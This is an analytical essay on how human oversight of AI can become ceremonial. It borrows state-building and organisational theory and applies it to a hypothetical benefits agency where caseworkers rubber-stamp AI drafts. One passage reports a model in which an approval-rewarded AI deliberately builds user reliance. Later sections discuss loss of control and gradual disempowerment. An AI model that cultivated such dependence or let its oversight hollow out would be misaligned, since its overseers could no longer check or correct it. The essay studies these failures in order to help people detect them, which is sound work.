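# How to tell whether human oversight of AI is real or only ceremonial

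## What state-building research says about form without function

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people check, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. For example, a caseworker may sign off a benefit decision that software has drafted, or a hospital committee may review a diagnostic tool before doctors use it. Many such arrangements put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an AI output before it takes effect. Oversight is ceremonial when people carry out its procedures but the procedures have little or no effect on what the AI system does. Real and ceremonial oversight are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a committee that no longer influences decisions can still meet, vote and keep good minutes.

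Research on state-building, the work of creating governments that can enforce laws and deliver services, has studied a similar problem for longer. One case is Solomon Islands, a Pacific country where an international mission came to restore security and justice after violent conflict in the early 2000s. The mission's showpieces were a modern jail and courthouse that cost millions of dollars. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year, and the jail held a handful of inmates. Meanwhile, a backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates visited infrequently, and officials got paid only when funds were available. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) conclude that the buildings did little to address the justice problems most Solomon Islanders have.

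### The main terms

The courthouse had the form of a justice system but little of its function. An institution's form is what it looks like, including its rules, buildings, meetings, organisation chart and signatures, while its function is what it does, which for a court is hearing and settling cases. Pritchett and colleagues argue that development policy has confused the two for sixty years, and that this explains much of the failure to put policies into practice.

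Isomorphic mimicry means keeping or copying the outward forms of a working institution, and having the legitimacy they bring, without performing its function. The phrase comes from biology ("isomorphic" means "having the same shape"), where an edible butterfly may escape predators because it resembles an inedible one. A ministry that adopts the organisation chart and manuals of another country's well-run ministry gains similar protection, because donors and citizens recognise these forms and continue to support it.

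An organisation is in a capability trap when its ability to do its job declines or barely improves over a long period, despite continued activity and reform. A weak organisation that is steadily improving is not in a capability trap, so a single assessment of performance cannot show whether an organisation is in one.

Premature load bearing means giving an organisation tasks beyond its present ability, which weakens it further. *Capability Traps?* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2010), an earlier version of the argument, traced the damage to wishful thinking about the pace of progress. Demands rise faster than ability, which declines or even collapses under the strain.

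Mimicry and premature load bearing reinforce each other. A police force with the same organisation chart and operating manual as the police in a well-governed country such as Denmark looks able to do the same work, so governments and donors give it that work. When the force fails, its design seems beyond criticism because the same design works in Denmark, so all it seems to lack is more money.

### Origins in the sociology of organisations

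The idea is older than its use in development. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that much formal structure, such as departments, job titles and written procedures, exists because the surrounding society considers it proper. A university keeps certain departments whatever their enrolment, and a bus company runs its required routes with or without passengers. Conforming gives an organisation legitimacy and resources and improves its chances of survival, whether or not the structure helps anyone do the job. Most theorists in the 1970s assumed that organisations have formal structures to coordinate the work, but field research kept finding that daily work departed from the structure.

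Conforming to the rules that society considers proper can make an organisation less efficient, because the rules are general and often do not fit particular cases. If managers enforced them strictly and measured the results, they would mostly produce a public record of inefficiency. Organisations avoid this by decoupling, which means separating the formal structure from daily work so that each can operate independently. Meyer and Rowan observe that goals then become vague and organisations report activities instead of results. Hospitals, for example, claim to treat patients but not to cure them. Performance data disappear from view, and inspections continue but become ceremonial.

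Such an organisation holds together through what Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence and good faith. Supervisors assume that staff are doing their jobs properly, staff assume the same of supervisors, and outsiders assume it of everyone. Meyer and Rowan insist that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent" and may even be the most sensible way to get people to do their best under rules that do not fit the work. People resist measurement, they argue, because evaluating a colleague's work withdraws the assumption of competence, which lowers morale. An organisation that depends on appearances therefore has the strongest reasons to avoid being measured. Meyer and Rowan illustrate this theory with examples but leave its propositions for others to test.

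Six years later DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, asked why organisations in the same field become so similar, and described three processes. In coercive copying, an organisation conforms because a government or funder it depends on expects it to. In mimetic copying, managers who do not know what works imitate others who seem successful. In normative copying, members of a profession, who share the same training and credentials, carry the same ideas from one employer to the next.

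The American public television station WNET was one of the cases behind the theory. Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* that the station depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had slashed, and had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. It had many small, autonomous departments, but consultants recommended a more top-down organisation that would make it seem modern, and WNET came to look like any other broadcaster.

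Powell (2023) summarised the theory in 75 words in a lecture also titled *The Iron Cage Revisited*. Where competition is fierce and poor performers fail, organisations grow alike because only certain designs survive. Where that pressure is weak, they grow alike mainly through the three kinds of copying, with mimetic copying in particular found in fields where success is ambiguous or unpredictable. Courts, schools and ministries mostly meet these conditions for copying, because poor performance seldom closes them and outsiders struggle to judge how well they are doing.

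### Evidence from three reforms

In 1996 the economist Jean Drèze led a survey of basic education in selected Indian states, which found 48 per cent of teachers absent in the rural areas it visited. The Indian government responded in 2001 with a national programme, Sarva Shiksha Abhiyan, which expanded school budgets, improved buildings, and hired and trained teachers. Enrolment and many other indicators rose, and many people regarded the programme as a major success. When the surveyors returned in 2008, they found more children enrolled and, in many places, better buildings, but the share of teachers absent was still 48 per cent.

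Pritchett and colleagues describe the second figure as still very preliminary, so the exact match deserves little weight. Schooling could also have improved somewhat even if the absence rate stayed the same, because a larger teaching staff puts more teachers in classrooms, though they also have more pupils to teach. The stronger evidence comes from ASER, a nationwide exercise that tests children district by district, which found no systematic increase in basic literacy and mathematics.

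After a civil war, Mozambique rebuilt its public finances, revising its finance laws and installing a modern information system that moves money more efficiently. On PEFA (Public Expenditure and Financial Accountability), the common framework donors use to assess public finance systems, it scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But it averaged a B on the indicators that cover changes on paper, such as laws and budget documents, and only a C on those that cover implementation. Its budget documents were exemplary, but it was largely unclear what happened to the money afterwards, with weak internal audit and little reporting from the units that deliver services. Officials in the ministries said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they did not have.

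One letter grade is a modest gap, and Mozambique's system did improve in some respects. The case is useful mainly because the assessors revealed the gap by using separate indicators for what existed on paper and what happened in practice. A single overall grade would have hidden the difference.

The Solomon Islands courthouse is the starkest of the three cases but the least informative about causes, because how a building fares in its first year may not predict how it fares in its tenth. Pritchett and colleagues picked all three cases because they knew them well, so the cases illustrate a pattern but don't show how common it is. Each of these services consists of a very large number of separate transactions that call for judgement, which helps to explain the pattern. A parliament needs to pass a good education law only once, but learning depends on millions of encounters between teachers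 and pupils every day. A visiting inspector can read the law in an afternoon but can observe only a few of those encounters.

### How many years to reach Singapore

Pritchett and colleagues wanted to show that the problem goes beyond a few cases, so they estimated how long weak states would take to become strong at their past rate of progress. Because good historical data on state capability are scarce, they used a shortcut based only on a country's present score and its date of independence.

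Myanmar is their worked example. They took an index of government effectiveness published by the World Bank and rescaled it so that Somalia, the lowest country, scores 1 and Singapore scores 10. In 2008 Myanmar scored 2.5. If it began at Somalia's level when it became independent in 1948, it had gained 1.5 units in 60 years:

1.5 ÷ 60 = 0.025 units a year

It still had 7.5 units to go:

7.5 ÷ 0.025 = 300 years

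The result depends mostly on the assumed starting point. Nobody measured Myanmar's capability in 1948, and setting it at the bottom of the scale credits the country with the greatest possible progress. Had it started at 1.5, the gain would be only 1 unit and the wait 450 years. Had it started at 2.5, it would have made no progress. The shortcut therefore errs in the countries' favor, which the authors intended because they were arguing that progress is slow. It also assumes that progress will continue at its past rate and that Singapore's capability will not change.

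Results for single countries depend heavily on the index. For Myanmar, two other indices of the same kind give 750 and 500 years. A separate set of ratings covering 1985 to 2009 gives 72 years for the quality of bureaucracy and infinity for corruption, because Myanmar was not improving on that measure. With estimates ranging from 72 years to never, none of these numbers can be read as a forecast.

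The general finding of slow progress is more robust. Averaged over the three indices for 2008, the fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years to reach Singapore's level, and the next fifteen would need 209. In the ratings that track change over time, the median country did not improve on either bureaucratic quality or corruption. These ratings are subjective and could miss small real gains, but they still fit badly with the expectation that aid and reform would bring weak states up to standard within a generation or two. By the paper's own account, life expectancy, schooling and incomes rose at unprecedented rates in many of the same countries, so other things can improve under a weak administration.

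### Why following the rules becomes the safe choice

Pritchett and colleagues look for the reason so much reform produces so little ability at three levels. Agents are the people who do the work, from managers to front-line staff. They work in organisations such as ministries, firms and charities. Organisations belong to a system, the wider political and administrative setting that determines which of them get money and approval.

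Every organisation needs legitimacy, especially when it makes hard trade-offs or has to answer for controversial results. It can earn legitimacy by showing what it has accomplished, or borrow it by pointing out that it works the way respected organisations elsewhere do. Which approach works better depends on the system, particularly on whether it leaves room for new ways of working and how it judges them. The possibilities lie on a scale between two extremes.

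| Level | Legitimacy comes from appearance | Legitimacy comes from results |
|---|---|---|
| System: room for new ways of working | Closed | Open |
| System: how it judges them | By fit with the agreed agenda | By whether they work |
| Organisation: how it justifies itself | Isomorphic mimicry | Demonstrated success |
| Agents: what leaders do | Collect and share out benefits | Create value |
| Agents: what front-line staff do | Too little, or only what the rules require | Adapt with care to the case at hand |

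For a clerk at the appearance end of the scale, following procedure is the safe choice, whatever she believes about the case in front of her. If she departs from procedure and the result is good, nobody notices, because nobody measures results. If the result is bad, she takes the blame for breaking a rule. If she follows procedure and the result is bad, she can defend herself by pointing to the procedure. Her manager faces the same calculation, and so does the donor, who can report at the end of the year how many training sessions took place and how many reforms the government adopted. Pritchett and colleagues add that people cling to the rules more tightly as conditions get worse and uncertainty rises, which is when the rules are least likely to fit.

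On this account, even competent, well-meaning people can fall into the trap, and replacing them seldom helps because their successors face the same incentives.

The usual reactions to failure do not change those incentives. A government can adopt a better policy, but if the new policy is as hard to carry out as the old one, it will also fail some years later. It can train staff, which seems plausible because staff in a weak organisation nearly always lack some skill, but more skill does not help much where the organisation is already overstretched. A donor can shield its own project from the surrounding ministry, and may end up with a long string of successful projects in a sector that never improves. Governments and donors can also spend more. *Escaping Capability Traps through Problem-Driven Iterative Adaptation (PDIA)* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2012) instead proposes reform that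 starts from a specific problem and adjusts as it goes.

Competition often changes the incentives in ordinary markets because customers can leave. The authors admit that it is little use for public bodies with a natural monopoly, such as the police.

### Krause's objection

Copying has a better record than all this suggests. Philipp Krause, then head of research at a budget-reform programme of the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, made the main criticism along these lines in *Of institutions and butterflies* (2013). He points out that the term "mimicry" changed its meaning as it passed between fields. In biology, mimicry benefits the mimic. DiMaggio and Powell held only that organisations copy without evidence that copying will improve their performance. Development writers came to treat mimicry as simply a fault.

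Krause's historical example is Japan under the Meiji emperor (1868–1912), which took its postal system from Britain, its police from France and its army from Prussia, and did very well with them. More recent cases are the budget reforms of Sweden in the 1990s, Chile at the end of that decade and Mexico in the mid-2000s. Swedish officials had seen a new index that ranked European countries by their formal budget rules, and did not want to stay near Italy at the bottom. Chile drew on internationally recognised ideas about performance management, and Mexico drew on Chile. Krause also argues that copying is sensible because hardly anyone knows exactly why an institution works, so a government that waited for proof before borrowing would wait a long time. The government's ability to adapt what it has borrowed is what matters.

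Krause defends even some insincere copying. If donors offer debt relief or cheap loans to governments that produce a certain kind of strategy paper, producing the paper is a rational way to raise money. That is a problem for the donors, but it may not be one for the government. He considers it actively harmful, though, when outside advisers plan and carry out reforms for a state too fragmented to act with a purpose of its own, which he calls institutional ventriloquism. In a study of eight countries emerging from conflict, seven had tried to introduce multi-year budgeting, often while officials were still struggling to make the annual budget credible, and only one of the seven succeeded.

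Pritchett and colleagues published before Krause, but their paper answers much of Krause's argument. They do not object to copying where one technical solution works everywhere, as with a vaccine. They object to it for work that requires many discretionary decisions in face-to-face dealings. In such work, they argue, organizations with different forms can perform similarly, and organizations with the same form can perform differently. Dutch schools reach or slightly exceed the average results of rich countries under an unusual system in which the state funds pupils to attend schools of their choice. Colonial administrations had identical structures but performed very differently.

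Krause agrees that pushing the same best practices on every government is a poor strategy, and that most copied reforms fail unless someone adapts them to local conditions. Pritchett and colleagues agree that good forms can come from abroad. They disagree about how often weak states can adapt these forms, and neither side has counted. Krause's successes are mostly states that could already act effectively, and he credits that ability for their success. These cases therefore do not show that copying rescues an organisation that starts with little ability, but they do show that an empty form is not proof of a trap. A new institution may be hollow in its first year but useful by its fifth, and only repeated measurement of what it does can distinguish it from one that is trapped.

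### How far the comparison with AI oversight holds

This research concerns schools, treasuries, courts and broadcasters, not AI, so applying it to AI oversight is an argument by analogy. The analogy can suggest how an oversight body might lose its function and where to look for signs of it, but it is not evidence that any particular body has done so.

The order of events also differs, because in Solomon Islands the courthouse came first and the working court was supposed to follow, whereas with AI oversight the function often came first. At a hypothetical benefits agency, caseworkers used to read each claim and decide it. The agency then brings in an AI system that drafts the decision, and keeps the caseworker's signature as the last step. The signature once recorded a judgement, and may now record only that the caseworker was given a draft. In that case the agency has kept a form that lost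 its function, rather than copied one from elsewhere, so the definition of isomorphic mimicry has to cover keeping a form as well as copying one.

The older literature offers some precedent for this. Meyer and Rowan mention, in passing in a paper about other things, that American schools once gave fairly specific training, which outsiders judged by strict standards of efficiency, and later provided vaguer services judged by certification. The schools stayed open throughout. Powell, looking back on the theory he helped to found, listed among its gaps the lack of an equivalent account of how established practices break down, so the theory is least developed on the process that matters most for AI.

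The reversed order makes detection easier in one respect. The benefits agency has years of decisions that people made without AI to use as a comparison, and it probably still employs some of those people. Solomon Islands had no record of a busy courthouse to compare with the quiet one. But the reversed order also makes detection harder, because the agency's caseworkers did the job well enough for years, and people still trust their signature for that reason, though it may no longer mean the same thing. A ministry that borrows its legitimacy from abroad has never shown that it can do the job, and a sceptic can point that out.

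The idea of premature load bearing applies only partly to the caseworkers. The Mozambican officials had to run a system that required skills they had never had. The caseworkers have the skills, at least at first, but they would be overloaded if the AI system drafted decisions faster than anyone could read them.

Some oversight bodies do follow the original order. When a company or ministry sets up a new board to review its AI systems, the board has a charter and a meeting schedule before it has influenced any decision. It is more like the new courthouse than the old agency, so Krause's point applies directly, and the board may still come to do the work it was set up to do.

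## How control passes to an AI while the procedure stays the same

The AI system can end up deciding most claims even though the benefits agency keeps its rules, its forms and its caseworkers' signatures. This can happen without anyone planning it or breaking a rule, through a series of changes, each of which saves time or money and looks sensible to the manager who makes it.

### One sign-off, step by step

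At first, the caseworker reads the claim, with its payslips, tenancy agreement and medical letters, and forms her own view before she opens the AI's recommendation. If the two differ, she goes back to the documents to find out why.

The agency then lets the AI prepare the file. A claim may run to sixty pages, so the software produces a one-page summary with a draft decision and a link to the original documents. The caseworker can still open them, but she now reads a summary written by the system she has to check first. If that summary omits a letter showing that the claimant's partner moved out in March, the draft will treat the couple as one household, and the caseworker will see no sign of the error on the page.

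Next, the volume rises. The AI writes drafts in seconds, so the agency stops replacing caseworkers who leave and bases the daily target on how many drafts the AI can produce. A caseworker whose load rises fivefold has a fifth of the time for each claim, so she can check any one claim thoroughly but not all of them.

By this point she seldom has independent grounds for disagreeing. She has not read the documents or worked out an award by hand for months, and a vague sense that a draft looks odd is a weak reason to reject a page of tidy reasoning. She still signs, and her signature has the same legal effect as before. An auditor would find the same last step in the old and new procedure manuals.

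The agency's director can end up in a similar position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is mainly about much larger dangers, describes an organisation that keeps its legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, but struggles to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The director has the authority to switch the AI off at any time, but if half the caseworkers have left, claimants will go unpaid. Independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions would make switching it off less disruptive.

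### Five causes

Workload, dependence on the AI for information, the AI's control of the agenda, lost practice and fear of blame can each turn a review into a formality. They often occur together, and an agency that removes one may still have the other four.

Extra time can relieve an excessive workload, but it does little for a caseworker who depends on the AI for her information and spends the time rereading its summary. Giving her the original documents would help, but only with the claims she sees. The AI may also control the agenda by selecting which claims go to a person and which options the draft offers. If it sends the claims it scores as routine straight to payment, she will never see the ones it wrongly scored as routine, however carefully she reads the rest. Lost practice is harder to notice, because a caseworker can have enough time and all the documents and still miss an error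 that she would have caught two years earlier.

Fear of blame can stop a caseworker from acting on her doubts about a draft. If she approves a wrong draft, she shares the blame with the software, its supplier and the manager who bought it. If she overrides a correct draft, by rejecting or changing it, she takes all the blame. Suppose her blame is 1 for a wrong approval and 4 for a wrong override, and she thinks the draft has a probability p of being wrong. Her expected blame is p if she approves and 4(1 − p) if she overrides, so overriding is safer for her only if p is above 0.8, and she will sign some drafts that she thinks are probably wrong.

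The fourfold penalty is an invented figure, and the evidence for this cause is indirect. Some of it comes from *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002), a study of an American carmaker. Supervisors there expected their managers to punish them for missing output targets, and one manager remarked that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened." Those employees were responding to production targets, not to an AI, but a caseworker who stops an error also prevents something that nobody will see.

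### A model of rubber-stamping

A conscientious overseer with no fear of blame may still choose to check less as the AI improves. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why with an economic model of a boss and a subordinate. It separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In the agency's case the caseworker is the boss and the AI is the subordinate. She becomes fully informed about a claim with probability E, which depends on how much effort she chooses to make. The AI becomes informed with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the decision she prefers, which is worth B to her. If only the AI is informed, she accepts its proposal, which is worth aB to her on average. The number a, between 0 and 1, measures how far their interests agree, and in the simplest version it is the chance that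 both prefer the same decision. If neither is informed, she gets nothing. Her effort costs g(E), which rises more and more steeply, so her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E)

She does best by adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains:

g'(E) = B(1 − ae)

The right-hand side is the benefit of finding out for herself, which is B minus the aeB she could expect from relying on the AI. This benefit shrinks as the AI becomes better informed or its interests come closer to hers.

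For a numerical example, let g(E) = cE²/2. Then g'(E) = cE, and her best effort is E = (B/c)(1 − ae). With B/c = 1 and a = 0.9, the results are as follows.

| Chance the AI is informed (e) | Chance the caseworker is informed (E) | Share of claims the AI's proposal settles | Share where she approves what she would have rejected if informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 23% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 58% | 6% |
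| 0.99 | 0.11 | 88% | 9% |

The rules are the same in every row. When the AI is better, she scrutinizes it less and most of the real authority passes to it, though she keeps all of the formal authority.

This need not be a mistake, because a well-informed AI that mostly shares her aims is useful. Her payoff, net of effort, rises from 0.60B in the first row to 0.90B in the last. The danger is that she misjudges a. If she believes that a is 0.9 when it is really 0.5, then at e = 0.99 she becomes informed only 11 per cent of the time, and on 44 per cent of claims she approves a decision she would have rejected if informed. Had she known the true value, she would have informed herself about half the time and approved such decisions on about a quarter of claims.

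Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a boss with several subordinates, which shows how workload reduces checking. With the same quadratic cost, a caseworker who oversees five streams of work spreads the same total effort across them, so E falls from 0.11 to about 0.02 in each. Adding reviewers can also make oversight weaker. If two people share the benefit of a good decision equally, each leaves some of the checking to the other. At e = 0.5, the chance that at least one of them is informed is about 0.38, compared with 0.55 for one person alone. Urgency also reduces checking, and if the boss trusts the subordinate enough, her best choice is to approve without looking at all.

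### What the model leaves out

The calculation assumes that the caseworker starts investigating before she knows whether the AI will have a proposal. In a sign-off, the draft is usually on her screen before she starts. Her best level of effort then satisfies g'(E) = B(1 − a), which doesn't depend on the AI's competence, e. With a = 0.9, she becomes informed with probability 0.10, whether e is 0.5 or 0.99. Having her wait for a draft instead of working on the claim herself therefore cuts her scrutiny from 0.55 to 0.10, even if the AI is no better than before. After that, scrutiny falls further only if she comes to trust the AI's aims more. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point about company directors and thesis examiners, who usually have to approve what they get if they wait for the documents before becoming involved.

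Other assumptions also fit an AI badly. In the model, an uninformed subordinate admits ignorance because a random proposal might turn out very badly for him. Software that drafts a decision on every claim doesn't indicate when it lacks information unless its designers build that in. The model also assumes that the boss never expects to lose by approving an informed subordinate's proposal, so she always accepts it when she knows nothing herself. The formula omits some of a caseworker's reasons to check, such as the harm she would do by wrongly stopping someone's rent money.

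The original paper also favours light supervision more than the agency should. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm does best when its managers are somewhat overloaded, because human subordinates work harder when the boss interferes less. A finished AI system doesn't try harder when its reviewer checks less, so the agency loses scrutiny and gets no extra effort in return.

Finally, the caseworker chooses only once, and checking takes her the same effort however long she has relied on the AI. In practice, both her reliance and her skill can change.

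### Reliance that grows with use

Someone who asks an assistant for driving directions may check the first few routes, find them correct and stop checking. A year later that person follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses this example to introduce a model of an AI that can only give advice. The share of behaviour that follows the advice, written ε, changes from one round to the next:

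next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.10 and δ = 0.02, if ε starts at 0.10, it reaches 0.19 after one round and about 0.63 after ten, and levels off at 0.83. These values are illustrative, but they show why a test on the day the agency installs the AI would reveal little about its eventual influence.

Oberman also proves that an AI rewarded for the user's approval in each round can earn more reward overall by deliberately building reliance, if it looks far enough ahead. In one example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. In this deliberately simplified model, the user either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The model leaves out, for example, a caseworker who uses a draft to spot a problem and then reaches her own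 conclusion.

Reliance can also grow without any such strategy. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term calibration debt for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have independent reason to. Repeated satisfactory use widens the gap, and serious failures may be too rare to close it. This can strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

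### Less practice, less skill, more deference

Growing reliance on the AI does the most damage when it also erodes the skill the caseworker would need to stop relying on it. Repenning and Sterman described how a loop of this kind leads firms into a capability trap. People meet today's targets by cutting maintenance and learning. Output rises at once, but the process later deteriorates, so people fall behind again and cut more.

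The idea comes from 64 interviews with 56 people at the carmaker's electronics division, about two improvement programmes under the same senior manager. One cut the average time to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one. The other, which aimed to speed up product development, missed most of its objectives. Engineers in the second programme had to document their designs in a shared library for later projects, but an engineer who skipped this finished her own project sooner. The library stayed small, so later projects had little to reuse.

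A caseworker maintains her skill by working through claims without the AI. On busy days she skips this practice because approving the AI's draft is much faster. As her skill fades, she takes longer to check a draft and finds fewer errors. This makes it more tempting to approve drafts without checking them, and she practises even less.

The early stages can look harmless. In the factories, the backlog of problems kept shrinking as long as staff fixed them faster than new ones appeared, even while managers were cutting the time for repairs. The cuts seemed safe until repairs fell behind, and by then the damage was hard to trace to decisions made months or years earlier. Experienced caseworkers give an agency a similar buffer, so its first year of reduced practice may do very little harm.

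The carmaker at least got a warning, because neglected machines eventually produce less. The agency's AI keeps drafting at the same rate however little the caseworkers know, and claims still go out on time. Only the caseworkers' ability to catch errors declines, and few agencies track that.

Managers may then make matters worse by misreading the cause. Repenning and Sterman found that managers tended to blame poor results on undisciplined staff. Putting pressure on staff seemed to prove the managers right, because staff produced more, but they did so by quietly dropping maintenance. One boss made a project manager call every hour until a late component met its specification. The component was soon ready and the boss seemed to have taken charge, but the team had already been working around the clock and the calls had only taken up its time. A benefits agency that responds to a bad decision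 by adding another checklist may likewise leave its staff less time to read claims.

If the agency tries to get out of the trap by setting aside time for unaided work, its backlog grows immediately, while any gain in skill comes later and is hard to see. But the theory is based on one company and mostly on people's memories, and how quickly a caseworker loses skill needs to be measured separately.

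### Fictional human oversight

Kasneci and Kasneci use the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to have human supervision but leave the reviewer practically unable to judge independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. The five causes at the benefits agency mostly match these. Workload takes away time, lost practice takes away expertise, dependence on the AI takes away evidence, and blame takes away the incentive to object. Control of the agenda limits authority, because a caseworker can't override a decision that never reaches her.

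Fictional oversight is similar to ceremonial oversight, but the term describes what the reviewer lacks rather than how little the review achieves. If a capable caseworker with plenty of time approves everything out of habit, her oversight is ceremonial but not fictional, and more time or training would not change her behaviour. Kasneci and Kasneci offer a framework and do not estimate how common the problem is.

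A caseworker can lose control without the AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. At the agency, the AI's summary can give the caseworker a distorted picture of the case, while the workload leaves little time to decide. If the AI has no aims about who should receive benefits, nobody controls the outcome. Chin and colleagues stress that this can happen with systems far below superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly everything).

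### Overseeing work that the overseer could not do

A caseworker could work out a housing award herself if she had the time. But extra time may not be enough for a committee reviewing an AI system whose reasoning none of its members could reproduce.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. A central bank that explains itself poorly, for example, must still answer to a legislature that can question and replace its governors. These checks are independent, so one can fail while the others hold, but each requires an overseer who can judge the bank's performance. If the overseer loses that ability, all the checks weaken together, and adding another committee that also lacks it does not help.

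In *State v. Loomis* (2016), one of Rost's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The court required warnings about the tool's limits and allowed the score to inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this distinction can hold when the gap in ability between the judge and the tool is modest, because the judge can still reach an independent view. If the judge could not, the score would in effect decide the sentence, even though the rule was the same.

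Rost mainly considers a hypothetical superintelligent system with a limited role in government. Several kinds of oversight fail even though the system at least tries to do its assigned job, because its good intentions do not help people judge its work. The argument is theoretical, and much depends on how far checking a result requires the ability to produce it. A computer can verify a formal proof that its user could never have found. There is no similar way to check whether a welfare policy is fair, since people first have to agree on what to check.

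### Gradual disempowerment

In a related argument about whole societies, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence without a sudden AI takeover and without AI systems coordinating to seek power. Firms and governments would adopt AI because it was better or cheaper than people at almost every task, including making decisions. Until now, these institutions have had to take some account of people because they could not run without them. A government, for example, needs officials willing to carry out its orders. If AI did the work, people might remain sovereign in name and keep voting and signing documents, but they would have much less power to make institutions serve them.

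The benefits agency could have a serious problem even if this larger thesis were wrong. Critics have objected to the thesis on several grounds, some of which are also relevant to the agency.

One objection is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its users want, would protect human control. People could ask it whether a proposed arrangement would lead to them losing power, and choose another if so. At the agency, an honest AI could mark the drafts it was unsure about and warn the director that caseworkers no longer had time to read the drafts. That would help, but the caseworker would still be relying on the AI to tell her when its work needed checking.

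Defenders of the thesis reply that giving everyone a faithful adviser would not necessarily solve problems that people have to solve together. A director may believe the warning and cut staff anyway, because other agencies have done so and the savings are already in the budget. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gives the analogy of monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human representatives, but people make all the important decisions, and some of those people care only about their own growth and security. The representatives may be unable to save the forest. The outcome also depends on whose wishes the AI follows. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that if AI remains a tool, the problem becomes who controls it and how much they care about everyone else. An AI aligned with a director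 who wants cheap decisions may not protect the caseworker's judgement.

The same paper accepts that laws could protect people even after they had lost their economic importance, if those laws still held. But it argues that such institutions last only if the cost they impose on the AI stays large relative to what it can produce.

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a slow problem leaves time to respond, and that people will understand it much better once it begins and can use powerful AI to help. This is a good reason not to design every remedy now, but it assumes that people will notice the change while they can still reverse it. Repenning and Sterman's work on factories suggests that a slow decline can be harder to notice than a sudden failure. And an agency that has dismissed its experienced staff cannot quickly rehire them.

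Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. This sociological argument is a strong objection to treating the outcome as inevitable. At the benefits agency, claimants can appeal, and a run of successful appeals could force managers to re-examine how caseworkers review drafts. That pressure comes mainly from wrongly refused claimants, since those who are overpaid have little reason to complain.

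## First step: state what the oversight is supposed to be able to do

Judging whether the benefits agency's caseworkers have lost control of its decisions requires knowing what control they were supposed to have. Organisations often describe oversight by its form, such as a caseworker reviewing every draft or a committee meeting monthly. An agency can meet such a description just by collecting signatures and holding meetings, so a test based on it would not show whether the caseworkers have any control. Meyer and Rowan's point about vague goals applies here, because an oversight body cannot be found to have failed if nobody has stated what it is supposed to do.

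A statement of what the oversight is supposed to do covers four things that someone can check later: which errors reviewers must catch, which decisions they can change, how fast they must act, and what happens when they say no.

It is easy to forget to state what must happen if the overseers object. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Anyone who had asked beforehand what would happen if the group objected would have learned that Ofqual didn't have to act.

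How quickly an oversight body must act depends on its purpose. A reviewer meant to prevent a wrongful refusal has to act before the letter goes out, because a successful appeal six months later may come after an eviction. A committee that meets monthly cannot do that job, but it can order changes to the software, and an organisation may need both kinds of oversight. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which uses data from many cases to redesign or retrain the system.

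### The benefits agency in numbers

Suppose that the agency's AI makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and that ten caseworkers, now working as reviewers, sign all of them. Each reviewer signs 100 in a seven-hour day:

420 minutes ÷ 100 = 4.2 minutes each

Suppose also that 3 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. That makes 30 a day, or about three for each reviewer, mixed in with 97 correct ones.

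A reviewer can check a sum or compare an address with a tenancy agreement in 4.2 minutes, but she would have only about four seconds a page to read a sixty-page claim. If a thorough check takes half an hour, the ten reviewers together can do 140 a day. If they choose those claims at random, they will closely examine only about four of the 30 wrong recommendations. The agency therefore cannot promise a thorough review of every claim with its present staff, although it may have done so in its procedure manual.

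### Five conditions for a real review

To review a recommendation properly, a person needs enough time, evidence that does not come from the AI, the competence to judge it, the authority to change the decision, and protection from being penalised for doing so. An organisation can provide any of these only on paper. The EDPS uses a similar list by Sterz and colleagues (2024), who require a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the ability to override in practice, and intentions that fit the role.

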